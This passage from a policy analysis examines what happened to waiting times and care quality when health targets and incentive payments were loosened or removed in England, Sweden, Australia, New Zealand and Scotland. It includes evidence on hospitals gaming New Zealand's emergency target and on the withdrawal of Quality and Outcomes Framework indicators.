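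Performance on the surviving standard then fell. According to the King's Fund, the NHS last met it in September 2015, and the regulations that removed the other two took effect on 1 October. The decline began before that change, as the waiting list had been growing since 2012 and the share within 18 weeks had been slipping since 2013. Between March 2015 and March 2019, before the pandemic, the share fell by 6.6 points, or about 1.65 a year. That is almost the same as the loss in the year after the 2010 suspension, even though the 92% threshold was formally in place throughout. Performance can evidently fall about as fast under a target that stays in place as it does after ministers suspend one, if demand outgrows capacity and the penalties weaken.

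### Where the standard stands in 2026

In June 2026 the median wait was 11.9 weeks and the 92nd percentile was 38.3 weeks. There were 105,711 waits of over a year, compared with 14,435 in April 2011, during the year without central enforcement. The waiting list has roughly tripled since then, but waits of over a year have risen about sevenfold, even though NHS England declared "zero tolerance" of them in 2013/14.

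The share of waits within 18 weeks rose by 4.3 points in the year to June 2026, but treatment may not account for all of this partial recovery. In June hospitals reported about 312,000 more waits starting than ending. A gap of that size every month would add more than three million waits a year, yet the list was 95,545 shorter than in June 2025. Hospitals must therefore be taking many entries off the list in other ways, which NHS England calls unreported removals. Some will be duplicates or patients who no longer need care, but the totals don't show how many. Admissions for treatment per working day fell by 2.4% over the year, while waits that ended without admission rose by 4.1%.

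Demand is still growing. Kirby reports that referrals have reached 21.7 million a year, and the Health Foundation sees this rise, mostly in referrals from family doctors, as an obstacle to the 2029 goal. The Institute for Government's *Performance Tracker 2026* (2026) concludes that NHS performance has stabilised under Labour but that the government is unlikely to meet any of its goals for the service.

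### The 48-hour rule for family doctors

The June 2010 decisions also ended the target for family doctors to offer patients an appointment within 48 hours. Iacobucci reported at the time, in *Government abandons raft of GP access targets*, that local health bodies could no longer press practices over this target or their opening hours. Ministers relaxed the four-hour limit for emergency departments as well.

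The evidence on appointments comes from a national survey of patients, which practices couldn't adjust in the way a hospital can adjust its waiting list. Stirling reported in the summer of 2010 that the share of patients able to get a consultation within two working days fell from 84% in 2008/09 to 80% in 2009/10. The share able to book more than two days ahead fell from 76% to 71% over the same period.

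Practices were still under the target in 2009/10, and some of their income depended on the answers to both questions. The fall that year therefore cannot be an effect of abolition, and comparing 2008/09 with a year after June 2010 would wrongly attribute it to abolition. If a later survey had found 78%, the result would have been two points lower than in 2009/10 but two points higher than expected from a continuing decline of four points a year. Two years of data are too few to establish such a trend, so neither comparison would reliably show the effect of abolition.

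Quick access and advance booking both got worse, which looks more like a general shortage of appointments than practices holding them back for urgent callers to meet the 48-hour rule. Holding them back would have improved quick access while making advance booking worse. Lansley dismissed the survey as too much like asking patients "whether they were grateful", and the government was considering replacing it.

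### Sweden's waiting list billion

From 2009 to 2014, the Swedish state paid regions, the elected bodies that run health care, for keeping waits short. The scheme was known as *kömiljarden*, the waiting list billion. It supplemented Sweden's care guarantee, which became law in 2010 and promises a first visit to a specialist within 90 days and treatment within 90 days of the decision to treat. Regions face no penalty for breaking the guarantee. The fullest account is *I väntan på vård* (2023), a report by Riksrevisionen, the national audit office.

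Each year the state offered one billion kronor to regions that met thresholds for specialist care. In 2009 and 2010, 900 million went to regions where at least 80% of patients had waited no more than 90 days, and the other 100 million to those that reached 90%. From 2011 the limit was 60 days, with thresholds of 70% and 80%. Qualifying regions shared each sum in proportion to their population, and the others got nothing. A region with a tenth of Sweden's people would earn 90 million from the larger sum if every region qualified, and 180 million if the qualifying regions had only half the population. Regions also had to report their waits to a national database, and health ministry officials visited regional leaders, who felt more pressure to show good results.

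Waits shortened until 2010 and then levelled off, even though the payments continued for four more years. The auditors could not establish whether hospitals had treated more people or only tidied their waiting lists. The national database was unsatisfactory until 2012, so earlier evaluations relied on poor data. The only independent source the auditors found with waits going back far enough was a register of patients with multiple sclerosis. It showed no clear shortening during the scheme, but they thought its measure of waiting was too flawed to support any conclusion.

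The same weakness undermines the evidence on what happened after the payments ended. Regions' compliance with the guarantee has worsened steadily, and the trend was clear before the pandemic. In 2022, only 47% of patients who had hip surgery had it within 90 days, ranging from 20.1% in Dalarna to 64.7% in Sörmland. But the auditors date the decline to roughly the past ten years, a period that includes the end of the scheme as well as the years after it. The figures become reasonably comparable only from 2014, the last year of payments, so there is almost no reliable earlier data from which to project a trend. Every region was also in the scheme, which leaves none to use as a comparison.

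Some regions relied less than others on national targets. Halland and Jönköping, which have a good reputation on waiting times, both set their own limit of 60 days, compared with 90 under the national guarantee. Their political leaders made waits a priority, and the auditors found that state schemes made less difference in regions that were already working on the problem. Both regions are also small and financially sound, so their experience may not apply widely.

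In 2019 the government brought back the billion in a new form, judging each region partly against its own earlier results. From 2020 it also covered waits in primary care. Comparing a region with its own past gives the worst performers a reachable goal, but it also risks a ratchet effect. The Swedish National Audit Office asked the government to have an agency measure how the new payments affect waiting times and whether they push other patients aside (*Waiting for health care*, 2023, English summary).

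## What happened in emergency departments when time limits were loosened?

Loosening a time limit should affect emergency departments sooner than waiting lists for operations, because an emergency department clears most of its patients every day, while a waiting list takes months to grow. England, Australia and New Zealand have all loosened emergency department limits. England lowered its threshold in 2010 and later let 14 hospital trusts stop reporting against it. Australia ended the payments attached to its target in 2014. New Zealand stopped publishing results in 2017, several years before formally retiring the target.

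### England's lower threshold

Patients in England should leave an accident and emergency (A&E) department within four hours of arriving, whether they go home, to a ward or to another hospital. In June 2010 Andrew Lansley cut the share of patients for whom hospitals had to meet this limit from 98% to 95%, the same month he suspended central enforcement of the 18-week limit. A department with 100,000 patients a year could now let 5,000 of them stay longer than four hours, up from 2,000. The Department of Health argued that doctors needed the extra time for patients with complex needs.

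Waits in the first three months of 2013 were the worst for nine years, and that April the largest departments dealt with only 92.9% of patients within four hours. The Independent's *Andrew Lansley blamed for A&E crisis in official NHS official* reports that the NHS Trust Development Authority, which monitored hospitals, concluded that loosening the standard may have had the "unintended consequence of removing priority" from it, and that the effect had compounded over three years. Once the standard mattered less, wards had less reason to discharge patients promptly, so beds stayed occupied and queues built up in emergency departments.

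This was a judgement in a board paper, with no comparison group. The authority also blamed staff shortages, growing numbers of elderly patients and the troubled launch of a telephone line for non-emergencies. The quick recovery also counts against the lower threshold as the main cause. By the first week of May, the large departments were back just above 95%. Milton Keynes, England's worst performer in 2012/13, became one of the best within about five weeks, after it opened a unit for less serious cases. The lower threshold may have left hospitals with less margin for a hard winter, but it didn't stop them from improving.

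Most of the later decline happened without further change to the threshold. The King's Fund finds that England has missed the 95% threshold every month since July 2015. In the major departments, the share had fallen to 71% by the last quarter of 2019, according to Nuffield Trust's *A&E waiting times*, more than 20 percentage points below the crisis level of April 2013. When the first lockdown cut attendances at all departments from almost 6.5 million a quarter to 3.6 million, the share in major departments rose to 90%. Patient numbers evidently had a large effect on performance, whatever the target.

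The government now sets lower interim thresholds, as it does for planned care. According to the National Audit Office, 95% is still the constitutional standard, but the latest goal is 85% by 2028–29. The goal for March 2026 was 78%, and hospitals reached 77.1%, which NHS Providers, the association of hospital trusts, calls the best result since July 2021. The audit office also found that the share of patients waiting at least 12 hours is three times what it was before the pandemic, according to Healthcare Management's *Percentage of people waiting 12 hours or more in A&E triples, report*.

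### Fourteen trusts stop counting four hours

England also ran something close to an experiment. In 2018 the prime minister asked Stephen Powis, the NHS medical director, to review its waiting-time standards. Powis proposed measuring the mean time patients spend in A&E, which reflects every patient's stay, not only stays near the limit.

Fourteen trusts tested the new measures from May 2019 to May 2023. Officials did not monitor them on the four-hour standard, "so as not to contaminate the study design", according to NHS England's *Impact of CRS Field Testing on A&E Timeseries* (2023). The trusts still reported how many people attended but no longer how many stayed over four hours. NHS England says later phases added measures of the time to a first assessment and the speed of care for critical conditions such as stroke and severe asthma.

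In November 2019, NHS England's *Measuring what matters* reported that stays over 12 hours had fallen faster at the test sites than in a control group, and that more patients seemed to be getting the help they needed to go home the same day. But the update gave no figures, covered only about six months and came from the organisation proposing the change.

The longer comparison went the other way. *Waiting times got worse at trusts that dropped A&E target*, by the health managers' trade journal HSJ, looked at patients who were admitted to hospital. Between the summers of 2019 and 2022, their median wait rose by about 2 hours 40 minutes at the test trusts and by just over 2 hours elsewhere. The difference-in-differences estimate is therefore that dropping the four-hour target lengthened admitted patients' waits by a little over half an hour. But HSJ also found that the test trusts had started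 with shorter average waits, so some of the extra increase may reflect the ordinary tendency of good performers to slip back towards the average.

The trusts' return to four-hour reporting gives a second estimate. In June 2023 they recorded 168,000 attendances within four hours and 79,700 over, so 67.8% were within the limit. NHS England calculated that including these trusts lowered the national figure by 0.7 percentage points. Since they handled about one attendance in nine, they must have been about 6 percentage points behind everyone else.

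| | Test trusts | Other trusts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | 90.0% | 90.9% | 0.9 points |
| April 2019, the last month before the test | 83.6% | 85.3% | 1.7 points |
| June 2023, the first month after it | 67.8% | about 74% | about 6 points |

The gap widened by about 5 points between the two Junes. NHS England concluded that the effect on the national figure was minimal, which is true, but only because the trusts were a small part of the total.

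Those 5 points are an uncertain estimate of the harm. The test trusts were slightly ahead of the others in November 2017 but were already slipping before May 2019. Two of them merged with neighbouring trusts during the test, so the organisations were not quite the same by the end, and the pandemic also fell within the test period. Patient Safety Learning's *‘Four-hour rush’ continuing at top A&Es*, which summarises another HSJ analysis, reports that officials substantially wound down enforcement of the four-hour target during the test. This makes the effect look smaller than it was, because the test trusts were being compared with trusts whose own target was weak.

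The same analysis found that many hospitals still treated a large share of their patients in the last ten minutes before the limit. If the test trusts had stopped this rush, the drop in their share of patients treated within four hours would exaggerate how much waits lengthened. But the median in the HSJ comparison also got worse, and hurrying a few patients through before the limit hardly changes a median, so some of the decline was probably real.

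Ministers effectively dropped the plan to replace the four-hour target. NHS England's *Statistical commentary July 2026* (2026) still advises caution when comparing the test period with later months, because the national series leaves out the 14 trusts' four-hour results for those four years.

### Australia stops paying

Australia's National Emergency Access Target came out of a 2011 agreement between the federal government and the states. It called for 90% of patients to leave the emergency department within four hours by 2015, and the federal government paid states for progress. The target and the payments ended in 2014, when the agreement was dissolved, but hospitals went on reporting their results to a public website.

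Performance improved while the funding lasted but stayed well below the target. Sullivan, Staib and colleagues (2016), in *The National Emergency Access Target (NEAT) and the 4-hour rule*, studied 59 hospitals and found that the share of patients leaving the emergency department within four hours rose from 56% to 70% between mid-2010 and mid-2014, and from 25% to 45% among those who needed a hospital bed.

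The evidence on what followed is thin. In *The impact of Australian healthcare reforms on emergency department time-based process outcomes*, Prang, Canaway and colleagues (2018) used an interrupted time series of 13 million visits to 34 hospitals in Victoria to compare 2006–2010 with 2011–2016. They found small improvements in most groups of hospitals, but they fitted a single trend to the whole later period, including the time after the payments ended. If the share of visits completed within the time limit had been 60%, 63%, 66% and 69% in the first four years and then stayed at 69% for two more, that trend would still rise by 1.9 points a year. If the share had instead slipped to 68% and then 67% in the last two years, the trend would rise by 1.5 points a year. The Victorian results are therefore consistent with a plateau or a modest decline after 2014, but hard to reconcile with a collapse.

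Whether looser limits harmed patients' health depends on disputed evidence about deaths. Sullivan and colleagues compared each hospital's deaths among emergency admissions with the number predicted by a statistical model from the patients' age, sex and diagnosis. For every 5-point rise in the percentage of patients who left the emergency department within four hours, the ratio of actual to predicted deaths fell by about 5.5%. The ratio was lowest, at 73 (27% fewer deaths than predicted), when about 83% of patients left on time. Few hospitals exceeded 83%, so it is unclear whether reaching 90% would have reduced deaths further.

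A hospital that hires more doctors may well have both shorter waits and fewer deaths, so the two could be correlated even if the target had done nothing. *Impact of the four-hour National Emergency Access Target on 30 day mortality*, by Forero, Man and colleagues, used a stricter test, comparing how fast deaths fell in 16 hospitals before and after the four-hour rule. Patients moved through the hospitals more quickly in three of the four states and territories. But deaths had already been falling, and the decline steepened clearly only in Western Australia, which had brought in its own rule in 2009. This comparison suits the question better than a correlation does, although 16 hospitals may be too few to detect a small benefit. Since researchers disagree about whether introducing the target saved lives, there is no firm basis for saying that removing it led to more deaths.

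### What New Zealand's six-hour target achieved

New Zealand's case is the best documented of the three. A Labour government introduced national health targets in 2007. When the National Party took office in 2008, it cut the list from ten to six, as the NZ Herald recounts, and added one for emergency departments. From July 2009, 95% of patients had to leave the department within six hours. The 20 district health boards, which ran the hospitals, reported every three months, and the Ministry of Health publicised the results in local newspapers. Boards that did badly were not fined, but they could expect a phone call from the minister.

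Jones, Wells and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of a national time target for ED length of stay*, projected the trends of 2006–2008 forward to 2012 and compared them with actual results across 5.8 million visits. Stays were 1.1 hours shorter than projected, and 2.9 hours shorter for admitted patients. Most of this difference came from stopping stays from getting longer, since the median was 3.2 hours in both 2008 and 2012. Readmissions within 30 days were about one percentage point higher than projected, so hospitals may have sent some people home too soon.

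Deaths in emergency departments fell from 1.3 per 1,000 visits to 0.7. Tenbensel's 2023 essay, *Health targets good politics, not always good policy*, gives a figure of about 700 lives saved in a year. That may overstate the target's effect, because deaths also fell by almost a third among patients admitted for planned treatment, who don't come through the emergency department. Freer beds and calmer wards might have helped these patients too, but so might something unrelated to the target.

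Hospitals could also satisfy the six-hour rule without shortening anyone's stay. Many opened short-stay units, wards where staff observe patients for up to a day or so, and the clock stopped when a patient moved into one. The share of emergency patients who went to such units rose from 4.7% in 2008 to 12.9% in 2012. Tenbensel, Chalmers and colleagues (2017), in *New Zealand’s emergency department target*, measured stays in four hospitals with and without this extra time:

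| Median stay, four hospitals together | 2008 | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported for the target | 4.3 hours | 3.7 hours | 3.3 hours |
| Including time in short-stay units | 4.6 hours | 4.2 hours | 4.3 hours |

The reported stay kept falling, but the full stay stopped improving after 2010. In the hospital that had started furthest behind, compliance rose from 55.5% just before the target began to 97.8% at the end of 2012. Yet a quarter of its patients had full stays of 12.9 hours or more in 2012, the same as in 2008. The early gains were real and came from better organisation, such as faster triage and earlier discharge from wards.

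### How hospitals gamed it

Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target*, looked for signs of manipulation in the same four hospitals. One test was to take patients with recorded stays of 360 to 369 minutes and measure the share at exactly 360, the last minute that met the target. Without manipulation, that share should be about 10%. It rose at all four hospitals and reached 24% at one.

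Another test measures the spike in departures just before the six-hour limit. It takes the percentage of admitted patients who left in the last 15 minutes before the limit and subtracts the average for the 15-minute periods on either side. If 9% left in those 15 minutes, 4% in the period before and 2% in the period after, the spike is 6 points. In 2009 only one of the four hospitals had a visible spike, and it was small. By 2012 three had spikes of about 4 points and the fourth had one of more than 8.

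One hospital also logged patients whom family doctors had sent to its short-stay unit as emergency visits of under 15 minutes, and by 2012 these visits made up 24% of its total. Tenbensel and colleagues think this made the target much easier to meet, but the effect seems to have been smaller. At 97.8% compliance, 2.2 of every 100 patients missed the limit. Without the 24 very short visits, 2.2 of the remaining 76 patients would have missed it, which is 97.1% compliance and still well above the threshold. Moving patients who were waiting into the short-stay unit probably mattered more.

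In interviews, staff at all four hospitals described taking patients off the computer while they were still in the department. One clinician called the practice "quite unsafe". The pressure came mainly from senior managers. Gaming was more common the closer a hospital came to the 95% target. The hospital that gamed least had less pressure from above, and some of its clinicians refused to take part. It never met the target. No outside body audited the times.

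Compliance of about 92% therefore overstated how well New Zealand's emergency departments were doing, and part of any later fall might reflect a return to honest recording. The data on gaming end in 2012, so the size of that part is unknown.

### When the regime ended

Officials and politicians give different dates for the end of the New Zealand targets, partly because the targets ended in stages. In June 2018 the health minister, David Clark, called the old targets not fit for purpose and confirmed that the government had published no results since August 2017 (RNZ's *Minister defends dumping health targets*). The NZ Herald also quotes him as saying that the ministry was still measuring performance and holding the boards to account. In a later notice, the Ministry of Health dated the end of the targets to June 2020. But in a parliamentary answer printed in Reti (2023), *How shifting health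 targets rendered the system aimless*, a later health minister, Andrew Little, said they were retired in June 2021, when a new set of indicators replaced them.

Little's answer is more specific and was written within about a year of the event, so June 2021 is the better date for the threshold's formal end. August 2017 matters more for measuring the effect. There were no fines, so publicity was the main consequence of missing the threshold, and most of it ended that month. The first year of lighter pressure was 2017/18, and the threshold formally remained for about three years after that.

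### Before and after the pandemic

Health New Zealand's *Health targets fact sheet* gives ten years of results. The last year unaffected by the pandemic was 2018/19, so the decline up to then can be separated from the decline afterwards.

| Share meeting the standard | 2016/17 | 2018/19 | 2023/24 | Change before the pandemic | Change since |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left emergency department within 6 hours | 91.6% | 87.2% | 68.8% | −4.4 | −18.4 |
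| Started cancer treatment within 31 days | 88.5% | 86.7% | 84.2% | −1.8 | −2.5 |
| Fully immunised at age two | 93.4% | 90.8% | 77.9% | −2.6 | −12.9 |
| Waiting under 4 months for a specialist | 99.4% | 89.8% | 61.5% | −9.6 | −28.3 |
| Waiting under 4 months for planned treatment | 97.9% | 89.6% | 61.8% | −8.3 | −27.8 |

Emergency department compliance had been slipping by about a third of a percentage point a year while the results were still public. Had that continued, it would have been about 90.9% in 2018/19. After two years, it was 3.7 points lower than that. In January 2020 the National Party, by then in opposition, pointed out that performance on emergency waits had worsened at all 20 boards under the new government.

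The 3.7-point fall in the emergency figure fits a loss of pressure, but a general shortage of hospital capacity would also explain it. Performance on both four-month waits in the table fell about twice as far over the same two years, and neither had been one of the old targets, although broader access to planned surgery had. Some of the emergency fall probably reflects strain on hospitals as a whole.

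Four-fifths of the fall in New Zealand's emergency compliance came after 2018/19. Simeon Brown, the current health minister, blames the "removal of health targets". But England kept its 95% standard, though with weaker enforcement, and its share of patients dealt with within four hours still fell by about 17 points, from 90.8% in June 2018 to about 74% in June 2023. New Zealand's six-hour share fell by 19 points between 2017/18 and 2022/23. The limits differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that New Zealand would have lost most of those points even if it had kept its targets.

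The cancer figure was much steadier, staying between 83.8% and 88.6% in all ten years even though faster cancer treatment had been one of the six targets. One reason may be that the 31 days run from the decision to treat, so someone who waits five months to see a specialist and then 20 days for surgery counts as a success. Doctors are also likely to put cancer patients first whether or not ministers are monitoring the figure. The earlier gain was also small. The figure rose by only 4.7 points between 2014/15 and 2016/17, and by 2023/24 it had lost 4.3 of them.

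### The targets return

National won the 2023 election and brought back targets for the same five measures from July 2024. The emergency target is again 95% within six hours, now with a deadline of 2030. The quarterly results below come from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC (2024) and *Shorter stays in emergency departments* (2026)), the Ministry of Health's *Health New Zealand performance report* (2026), the National Party's *Health targets* (2025) and a second release that December, and the New Zealand Government's *Health targets* (2026).

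| Left within 6 hours | 2023/24, before the targets | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September | 68.0% | 67.5% | 68.9% |
| October to December | not given | 72.1% | 74.1% |
| January to March | 70.0% | 74.2% | 74.4% |
| April to June | 71.2% | 73.9% | 76.3% |

The government measures progress from a baseline of 68.0%, which comes from a winter quarter and so is among the worst of the year. The latest figure is 8.3 points higher. A fairer comparison, between April to June 2026 and the same months of 2024, gives a gain of 5.1 points. The four-quarter average rose by 1.5 points between the first and second years of the restored target. At that pace, hospitals would need about 14 more years to reach 95%.

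Even this gain has other possible causes. DPMC lists $25 million to prepare for the 2026 winter, 84 extra hospital beds and $164 million over four years for urgent care outside hospitals. The money arrived alongside the target, though the improvement is more impressive because emergency attendances were still rising. The cancer figure also recovered, to 87% in April to June 2026, helped by $604 million for new medicines and other drug funding.

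Ministers promised "an appropriate level of audit mechanisms" this time. Tenbensel had argued before the election that independent checks could reduce gaming, though they would increase bureaucracy and distrust, and that immunisation rates were harder to game. Checks are still needed. One of the measures that DPMC credits with helping the six-hour result is a new surgical assessment unit in Dunedin, and hospitals moved patients into similar units to stop the clock a decade earlier. The Dunedin unit may well be good for patients. To find out, the government would need to publish patients' total length of stay, including time in such units.

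## What happened to family doctors' care when payments for meeting indicators stopped?

Hospital targets in England and New Zealand worked mainly through managers, who risked their reputations or their jobs. Most family doctors in the United Kingdom own the practices they work in, so the government can tie their income directly to their performance. The NHS did this in April 2004 with the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF), which paid practices according to the share of their patients who received particular kinds of care. Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*, describe it as one of the largest schemes of its kind in the world. It began with more than 150 indicators and supplied 20–25% of practices' income. Kontopantelis, Springate and colleagues, in *Withdrawing performance indicators*, put its cost at over £1 billion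 a year. The scheme raised the average income of non-salaried doctors by £23,000, or about 30%.

The scheme was partly meant to raise doctors' pay. Morale was low and practices struggled to recruit, so the government and the profession agreed that doctors would deliver better care and earn more for it. England later dropped a few indicators in 2006, eight in 2011, many more in 2014 and 32 in 2025, while Scotland abolished the whole scheme in 2016. Because practices keep electronic records, researchers could track the same task for years before and after the payment for it ended.

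### How the payments worked

A practice earns QOF points, and each point has a cash value. NHS England's *Quality and Outcomes Framework, 2025-26* (2026) gives the latest value as £225.49, which the NHS adjusts for the size of the practice and the number of its patients with each condition. Most clinical indicators have two thresholds. Below the lower one the practice earns nothing, at the upper one it earns every point on offer, and between them the points rise in proportion:

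points earned = maximum points × (share reached − lower threshold) / (upper threshold − lower threshold)

One indicator is the share of patients under 80 with high blood pressure whose latest reading is 140/90 or less. For 2025–26, NHS England's *Changes to the GP Contract in 2025/26* set the thresholds for this indicator at 40% and 85% and the maximum at 38 points. A practice that reaches 70% earns 25.3 points, or about £5,700. Each further percentage point earns it about £190, up to 85%.

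Practices can also leave patients out of the calculation, for instance if a patient refuses treatment or does not answer two invitations. These omissions, now called personalised care adjustments, are most common for chronic lung disease, at 28.5% of eligible patients, according to the technical annex to NHS England's *Quality and Outcomes Framework, 2025-26*. If a practice has 100 such patients, leaves out 28 and treats 65 of the other 72, its score is 90% although only 65% of its patients received the care. Kontopantelis and colleagues counted the omitted patients, so that a change in who was left out could not affect their results.

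The scheme counts a missing measurement as a failure. For example, if a practice has no recent blood pressure reading for a patient, the scheme treats that patient's blood pressure as uncontrolled, so a payment for controlling blood pressure is also a payment for measuring and recording it.

### Why governments dropped indicators

Three indicators were dropped in 2006, one because new evidence had cast doubt on the value of flu vaccination for people with asthma, and two because they overlapped with broader indicators. In 2011, indicators were dropped because practices were already doing the work for about nine in ten patients. The work was still good practice, but there was little left to gain by paying for it, and the money could go to something that needed improving.

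Ho and colleagues write that ministers came to feel locked into paying to maintain quality when they had wanted it to improve. Doctors saw their practices' income fall steadily after inflation. Many people on both sides also disliked the paperwork. Roland and Guthrie (2016), in *Quality and Outcomes Framework*, wrote of "growing disenchantment" in England while Scotland was abandoning the scheme to reduce bureaucracy and give doctors more time with patients.

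Retiring an indicator once performance has levelled off makes sense only if performance will last without the payment. Practices had built lists of patients with each condition and systems for calling them in, which gave reason to hope that it would.

### Eight indicators that stayed level

Kontopantelis and colleagues published the first large test in 2014. The national database stopped monitoring an indicator once it left the scheme, so the team rebuilt eight withdrawn indicators from the medical records of 644 practices and 13.8 million patients. The two that left in April 2006 covered flu vaccination for patients with asthma and blood-level checks for patients taking lithium, a drug for bipolar disorder. The six that left in April 2011 covered blood pressure, cholesterol and blood sugar measurements for patients with heart disease, diabetes or stroke.

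For the 2011 group, the researchers predicted each practice's score in 2011/12 from its previous three years and from similar indicators that still earned money. They tested the method by pretending that payments had stopped a year earlier, when nothing had changed, and it correctly showed almost no effect. The same test failed for the 2006 group, so they compared scores from 2005/06 with those from 2011/12.

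Performance hardly changed. Blood pressure measurement stayed between 92% and 94%, and lithium monitoring rose from 91.1% to 92.5%. The largest fall among the withdrawn indicators was in cholesterol measurement for heart disease, which was 1.2 percentage points lower than predicted. That is between two and three patients in an average practice and more than 21,000 across the country.

For seven of the eight indicators, practices still had a financial reason to do the work after the payment stopped, because another payment depended on it. For example, a practice no longer earned money for measuring a diabetic patient's blood pressure, but it still earned money for controlling it and couldn't claim that payment without a measurement.

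The vaccination indicator is more informative because the payment really had ended for most asthma patients. About 67% were neither over 65 nor had another condition for which vaccination still earned money. The medical case for vaccinating them had weakened too, yet after six years the adjusted vaccination rate was only 0.7 percentage points lower. The indicator had been worth at most £1,527 a year to an average practice, so practices lost little money when it ended, and those that ran flu clinics every autumn anyway would have had to make an effort to leave these patients out.

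### England's larger withdrawal in 2014

In April 2014 England removed many more indicators, and this time some had no related indicator left in the scheme. *Retired QOF Indicators* (2016), a post on a website about family doctors' contracts, explains that much of the money went into the global sum, the basic payment a practice receives for its registered patients. Practices therefore kept much of the income without having to do the work for it, so a fall in performance would be hard to blame on lost income.

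NHS England planned to keep collecting data for some of the withdrawn indicators, but for technical and other reasons the first results covered only just over half of practices. Minchin, Roland and colleagues (2018), in *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives*, instead used electronic records from 2,819 practices with more than 20 million patients. They ran an interrupted time series analysis from 2010 to 2017 on 12 withdrawn indicators and six for which practices were still paid.

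All 12 withdrawn indicators fell in the first year, while the six others changed little. The smallest first-year fall was 5.8 percentage points, for noting whether patients smoked. The largest was 62.3 points, for noting that patients with high blood pressure had received advice about their way of life. Isles (2018), in *Removal of GP incentives associated with decline in quality of care*, gives the position after three years:

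| Withdrawn indicator | Change after three years (percentage points) | How it gets into the record |
|---|---|---|
| Lifestyle advice, high blood pressure | −71.6 | Staff enter it |
| Advice before pregnancy, epilepsy | −65.9 | Staff enter it |
| Patient free of seizures, epilepsy | −53.6 | Staff enter it |
| Blood sugar test, serious mental illness | −37.5 | Laboratory result |
| Cholesterol controlled, stroke | −16.8 | Laboratory result |
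| Cholesterol controlled, heart disease | −10.1 | Laboratory result |
| Thyroid test, underactive thyroid | −9.2 | Laboratory result |

The laboratory measures with data for both one and three years after payments stopped fell in the first year and had changed little by the third. Thyroid testing was down 12.1 points after one year and 9.2 after three, and cholesterol control in heart disease was down 10.7 points and then 10.1. This pattern fits the simple economic account, in which effort drops when the reward does, better than it fits a slow decay of good habits.

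### Scotland abolishes the scheme

Both English studies are weakened by the fact that officials chose which indicators to remove. They picked those where quality was high and stable or where the work seemed less important, so withdrawing payment may have a different effect on the others. Scotland removed the payments for all indicators in April 2016 and kept collecting data on some of them for three years.

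Morales, Minchin and colleagues (2023), in *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives*, compared Scotland with England, where the payments continued. They used 16 indicators that both countries measured in the same way from 2013–14 to 2018–19, in 979 Scottish practices and 7,921 English ones at the start. They calculated how far each country's performance departed from its earlier trend and subtracted England's departure from Scotland's. Like Kontopantelis and colleagues, they included the patients whom practices could leave out when payments were calculated.

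After one year 12 of the 16 indicators were significantly lower than the comparison implied, and after three years 10 were. These are eight of them, with blood pressure control meaning a latest reading of 150/90 or less:

| Indicator | Scotland 2013–14 | Scotland 2018–19 | Estimated effect at three years (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care plan, serious mental illness | 64.9% | 24.3% | −40.2 | −45.5 to −35.0 |
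| Foot check, diabetes | 80.0% | 64.4% | −22.8 | −33.9 to −11.7 |
| Blood pressure controlled, artery disease in the limbs | 85.3% | 69.0% | −18.5 | −22.1 to −14.9 |
| Blood pressure controlled, hypertension | 79.0% | 65.2% | −13.7 | −19.4 to −7.9 |
| Blood pressure controlled, diabetes | 85.7% | 77.0% | −10.4 | −13.0 to −7.8 |
| Blood sugar within the loosest limit, diabetes | 78.2% | 75.6% | −5.0 | −8.4 to −1.5 |
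| Flu vaccination, diabetes | 78.2% | 69.0% | −2.4 | −7.2 to 2.5 |
| Drugs to prevent clots, heart disease | 91.7% | 90.1% | −1.4 | −3.3 to 0.6 |

The vaccination row shows why the comparison matters. Vaccination of Scottish diabetics fell by 9.2 points over the five years, but the rate was already falling by 1.4 points a year before 2016. After accounting for that trend and England's figures, the estimated effect of abolition is 2.4 points and could be zero. When Kontopantelis and colleagues did their study, a separate scheme also paid practices across the UK for vaccinating everyone over 65. If Scottish practices still received that money after 2016, it may have helped keep vaccination up.

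For mental health care plans, the first-year drop was almost the same whether measured from Scotland's data alone (30.4 points) or by comparison with England (31.0 points).

The study has only three yearly figures on each side of the change, about the minimum for drawing a trend. When Scotland ended the payments, it also introduced a new approach to improving quality, which may have made up for some of the loss. Still, Morales and colleagues knew of no national policy that targeted these indicators, and a local one would be unlikely to explain gaps this large.

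A smaller change in Tower Hamlets, east London, gives weaker evidence in the same direction. When practices there could choose to leave the scheme, 29 of the 36 did. *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)* reports a small but significant fall in achievement among those that left, to an average of 88.5%, while the seven that stayed averaged 94.2% and did not change significantly. The two groups had scored about the same before. However, the practices that left also did worse on all five of the indicators in the analysis that still earned them money, which the removal of payments can't directly explain. These practices may have become less careful about records generally, or they may have been less interested in the scheme to begin with.

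### Did practices lose more than they had gained?

Ho and colleagues systematically reviewed 30 studies, 11 of which had enough data to calculate effects on a common basis. For each indicator, they estimated the difference between actual performance and what the earlier trend predicted. They reported the median because they thought it made no sense to average foot checks with flu vaccinations as though there were a single true effect. The table gives the medians in percentage points.

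| Type of indicator | One year after payment began | Three years after payment began | One year after it ended | Three years after it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All indicators | +6.1 | +0.7 | −10.7 | −12.8 |
| Simple tasks, such as measuring blood pressure | +5.8 | +0.6 | −16.0 | −18.0 |
| Complex tasks, such as diabetic foot or eye screening | +24.3 | +10.1 | −36.6 | −46.1 |
| Results, such as controlled blood pressure | +2.6 | −0.7 | −8.0 | −12.7 |
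| Treatments and vaccinations | +3.8 | +3.2 | −3.2 | −2.8 |

The two halves of the table use different points of comparison, so the gain and the loss they show are not directly comparable. Practices gained less than a point over three years and then lost almost 13. If those figures were comparable, patients would have ended up far worse off than if practices had never been paid for meeting indicators. That would match the Israeli day-care centres, where parents were late more often after the fine was removed than before it was introduced.

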